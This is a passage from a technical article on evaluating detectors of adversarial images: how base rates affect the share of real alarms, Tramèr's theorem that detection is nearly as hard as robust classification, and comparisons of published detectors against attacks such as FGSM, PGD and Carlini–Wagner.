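p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

| Attacks among the images | 96% detection, 1% false alarms | 81% detection, 28% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 74% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 2.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.8% | 0.29% |

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 96% of attacks and flags 1% of clean inputs will be right in only 8.8% of its alarms. Raising detection to 100% increases that share to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead increases it to 49%.

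Researchers usually test detectors on equal numbers of attacked and clean images, as in the table's top row. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a 2% false alarm rate and reports precision, the share of alarms that are real, on a balanced set. At that false alarm rate, a detector that caught every attack would have a precision of 98% on the balanced set, but under 5% if one image in 1,000 were attacked.

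Accuracy on a balanced set is even harder to interpret. *FeatureLens* (2025) reports scores of about 98% on PGD images for one version of its detector. If the accuracy is 98%, the rates of missed attacks and false alarms add up to 4%, but the accuracy doesn't show how that total is divided. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, the share of alarms that are real could be anywhere from 2.4%, if all the errors are false alarms, to 100%, if all are missed attacks.

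The area under the ROC curve covers every possible threshold, including many with more false alarms than a defender would accept. In *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), one detector had an area of 71.5% on photographed house numbers, but at a false alarm rate of 5% it caught 2.4% of the attacks, fewer than flagging 5% of images at random would have caught.

The number of clean test images also limits how precisely a study can estimate the false alarm rate. *NeuroTrace* (2026) tests its detector on 200 clean and 200 attacked CIFAR-10 images per attack. Even if the detector flagged none of the 200 clean images, its true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

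### When a defender can live with false alarms

A low share of real alarms is tolerable if each alarm takes little work to check. In the first example, the detector flags 1,095 of 100,000 images, and a website could send those to a slower test or a human reviewer. If the perturbation doesn't change the correct label, the reviewer can spot the error without seeing the perturbation, for example when the classifier calls a photograph of a bus an ostrich.

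A detector with the same rates would be useless in a car that brakes at every alarm. If the camera takes 30 pictures a second, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean about 18 false alarms a minute.

Detection is easier when many attacked images come from one source. Suppose a user uploads 100 images to a detector that flags 81% of attacked images and 28% of clean ones. It would flag about 81 images if all were attacks and about 28 if all were clean. If errors on different images are independent, blocking anyone with 55 or more flagged images would almost never confuse these two cases. But if only ten of the images were attacks, the expected count would be 33, too close to 28 to tell this user from one who uploaded only clean images. Errors may not be independent either, since a camera that takes grainy pictures could set off the detector on every one.

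Tests for whole batches also raise false alarms. The one that Grosse and colleagues used wrongly rejects about 5% of clean batches. If one batch in 1,000 consisted of attacks and the test caught every such batch, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Grosse and colleagues compare the test's role to an intrusion detection system's, which can warn a defender that an attack is under way.

### Attackers who know about the detector

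Detectors that caught attacks designed without knowledge of them have repeatedly failed against attacks designed with that knowledge. A detection rate measured only on the first kind of attack therefore can't show how a detector will perform once attackers learn of it.

A detector that an attacker can evade may still make the attack harder. In Carlini and Wagner's re-test, some detectors forced the attacker to make larger changes to MNIST images, sometimes large enough for a person to notice. This helps the defender, but only to a limited extent. Grosse and colleagues report a similar effect on one of their non-image datasets, where the outlier class caught few attacks, but fooling the model took a perturbation 150% larger than before.

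### Is detection easier than classification?

Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than building a classifier that resists attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. For the proof, a detector is a classifier with one extra output, "reject". It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

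- It labels x itself correctly, which excludes a detector that rejects everything.
- For every image within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The L0, L2 and L∞ sizes all qualify. Given a detector that is robust on some share of images at distance ε, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier, with no reject option, that is robust on at least the same share at distance ε/2. It works as follows:

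1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If the detector accepts the image, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and return that label.
3. If no such image exists, return a random label.

Suppose ε is 8 grey levels and an attacker has changed every pixel of x by at most 4. If the detector rejects the attacked image, the search is certain to find an image that the detector accepts, because x is within 4 levels and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, but that image is within 4 levels of the attacked one and so within 8 of x. At that distance the detector accepts only images that it labels correctly, so the classifier returns the right answer.

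Tramèr compares the construction to decoding error-correcting codes. If a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because turning one codeword into the other takes three flips. The receiver can correct only one flipped digit, by choosing the nearer codeword.

An extreme case shows why the distance has to shrink. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST digit into the same uniform grey square. No classifier can recover the digit from that square, but a detector can reject it. Detection at ε is therefore easier than classification at ε, so the theorem compares it with classification at ε/2.

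The classifier is inefficient because it has to search so many candidate images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each can take up to nine whole-number levels within 4 of its current one. That gives up to 9³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. An optimiser could search faster, but it might miss the images the detector accepts, because the detector is usually a neural network and the problem isn't convex. Tramèr offers the construction as a way to compare claims, not as a practical defence.

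Tramèr also proves the converse result that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into an inefficient detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any other image within ε/2. The proof relies on a point halfway between the original and the attacked image. With continuous pixel values, such a point always exists under L2 and L∞, but not for an L0 change of three pixels. Tramèr nevertheless states the result for any distance measure.

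### Using the theorem to check a claim

To apply the theorem to published detectors, Tramèr starts from 100% and subtracts a detector's false alarm rate, its rate of missed attacks and its classifier's error on clean images. The result is a lower bound on the robustness that the detector's results imply. For attacks with an L2 size of up to 4.0, one CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56%. By the theorem, someone could then build a classifier that is at least 56% accurate under any attack of size 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was 10% accurate under such attacks.

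He checked 14 detectors this way. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier more robust than any then known. Four of those 12 use methods described earlier:

| Detector | Images | ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
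| Principal components | ImageNet | L∞ 10 grey levels | at least 76% | 30% |

The gap in the last row is less certain than it looks, because Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their detector on shrunken ImageNet photographs, which may not be comparable with full-sized ones.

None of the papers that presented the 14 detectors claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr thinks it more likely that they got their results because the attacks in their tests were too weak. One paper reported good detection results on MNIST for L2 changes of up to 8.9. That is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker allowed changes that large could replace one digit with another.

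### Limits of the argument

The check can't prove a claim wrong, because it assumes that a classifier with unlimited time to search would be no more robust than existing ones. Tramèr says nobody knows whether that is true. His evidence for it is that robustness seems to be limited by data, not computation. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new images. The theorem uses no extra training data, so he would be surprised if the classifier it implies were much more robust.

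Tramèr names other cases where the theorem is of little use. It doesn't cover proofs that robust classification is computationally hard, because the classifier built in the theorem may take unlimited time to run. It doesn't apply to adversarial patches, where the attacker may repaint one region of an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. It is also less informative about certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, because unlimited computation would clearly help there. Even so, published certified results fit the theorem closely. A certified detector reached 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8 grey levels, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4.

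Tramèr treats the detectors' scores as estimates for the worst possible attack, although most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks. That is fair if a paper claims general protection. But the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches every ordinary FGSM image, because such a detector need not be robust to anything else.

"Nearly as hard" also means that detection could still be usefully easier than classification. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers in Tramèr's comparison were 85% accurate at 2 grey levels and 79% at 4. By the converse theorem, a detector could reach 85% at 4 grey levels, six points more than the classifier, if it were feasible to run.

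### Eight detectors, one set of attacks

Most papers test their own detector on attacks they chose themselves, so the scores are hard to compare. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) tested eight detectors on the same untargeted attacks and four image sets, and reported the false alarms for each. All the attacks were made without knowledge of the detectors.

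The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 for five of the eight detectors. NSS uses statistics of natural photographs and was trained on images attacked with PGD. The other four were trained only on clean images. Of these, MagNet flags images that an autoencoder reproduces badly, SFAD combines several classifiers that can withhold a prediction, and NIC checks whether the activity in each layer of the network looks normal.

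| Attack | NSS | Feature squeezing | MagNet | SFAD | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8 grey levels | 87.6% | 29.3% | 0.7% | 67.9% | 43.6% |
| FGSM, 32 grey levels | 99.7% | 32.8% | 100% | 92.6% | 87.3% |
| PGD, 8 grey levels | 57.1% | 8.2% | 0.6% | 29.5% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 27.5% | 56.2% | 13.2% | 87.7% | 61.7% |
| JSMA | 47.1% | 78.2% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 51.6% |
| False alarms | 6.6% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 10.1% |

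The ranking of detectors depends on the attack. A defender who tested only FGSM would choose NSS. It did even better on MNIST, where it caught every FGSM image with no false alarms, but it caught only 0.01% of JSMA images there. MagNet missed nearly all FGSM images when the attack changed pixels by 8 grey levels, and caught all of them at 32. The trained detector similarly failed when ε was smaller than the value it had learned from.

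Feature squeezing caught more JSMA and Carlini–Wagner images than FGSM images. This fits the idea that FGSM often lands well beyond the decision boundary, where simplifying the image doesn't restore the original label. PGD keeps increasing the loss up to its limit, which may explain why squeezing did worst against it.

The rates also depended on the network that the attacker used. A detector called LID, which uses the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours inside the network, detected 94.4% of PGD images at 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. When Aldahdooh and colleagues computed the same attack on a separately trained network that differed only by one extra dropout layer, LID detected 2.8% of the images. By contrast, Grosse and colleagues had found that their outlier class detected a larger share of images when the images were made on another network.

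Results on simple images did not carry over to harder ones. Feature squeezing caught an average of 95% of attacks on MNIST, 44% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on Tiny-ImageNet. NIC caught 100% of attacks on Tiny-ImageNet but also flagged 10% of clean images, so if one image in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations rarely use FGSM as the main test. FeatureLens runs it alongside PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial images. Two rival detectors did reasonably well on the gradient-based attacks and much worse on DAmageNet. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) tests FGSM, its iterative version, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool on small images, and describes FGSM on CIFAR-10 as one of the "simpler settings". Corbino's gradient statistic is an exception because it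 was tested on only two attacks, one of them FGSM, both at 16 grey levels. That test did not measure a false alarm rate or include a detector-aware attack.

More studies now include attackers who know about the detector, but the terms for what an attacker knows can mislead. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack and Square Attack, with both "limited knowledge" and "perfect knowledge" attackers. Its "limited knowledge" attacker is unaware of the detector, a case Carlini and Wagner called "zero knowledge".

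*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that scored lower against attacks that took it into account. The detector measures how strongly an image matches a fixed list of text descriptions. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it on repeated FGSM with momentum, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack and an attack that bends the image, but not on plain FGSM. The L∞ attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 10 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 8 on STL-10, a set of 96×96 photographs. When the attacks ignored the detector, the area under the ROC curve was above 90% in every test. In a separate comparison with detector-aware attacks, it averaged 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10.

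They report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate only when comparing versions of the detector. The full version caught 92.85% of PGD images while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, under 2% of its alarms would be correct.

*GraphRectify* (2026), by the same two researchers, trains its detector on PGD. Its final test uses only detector-aware attacks. One of the four is FGSM, with a single step of 8 grey levels. Withstanding it is weak evidence of robustness, because one step gives the attack little chance to fool both the classifier and the detector.

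Their most demanding test is in *Learning to Verify*, which leaves out FGSM altogether. A second network, trained on detector-aware attacks, checks whether it agrees with the classifier's label. These are its detection rates when the attacker knows about it:

| Images | Attack | At 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L∞ 8 grey levels | 21.5% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner style, L2 3.0 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
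| STL-10 | PGD, L∞ 8 grey levels | 29.0% | 46.9% |
| STL-10 | Carlini–Wagner style, L2 3.0 | 47.2% | 62.0% |

Four older kinds of score, including the classifier's own confidence, caught at most 0.6% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false alarm rate. The new detector catches far more, but it still misses most attacks. If one input in 1,000 were a PGD attack and the false alarm rate were 1%, about 2% of the detector's alarms would be real.

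Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat the L2 results as a limit on robustness across types of change, but the sizes of the changes may explain much of the pattern. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ limit of 8 grey levels allows an L2 size of at most 1.74, so the L2 limit of 3.0 allowed much larger changes. A full-size STL-10 photograph has nine times as many values, so 8 grey levels allow an L2 size of up to 5.2. The L2 limit of 3.0 was therefore the tighter one on STL-10, where the detector caught more of the L2 attacks than of the PGD attacks.
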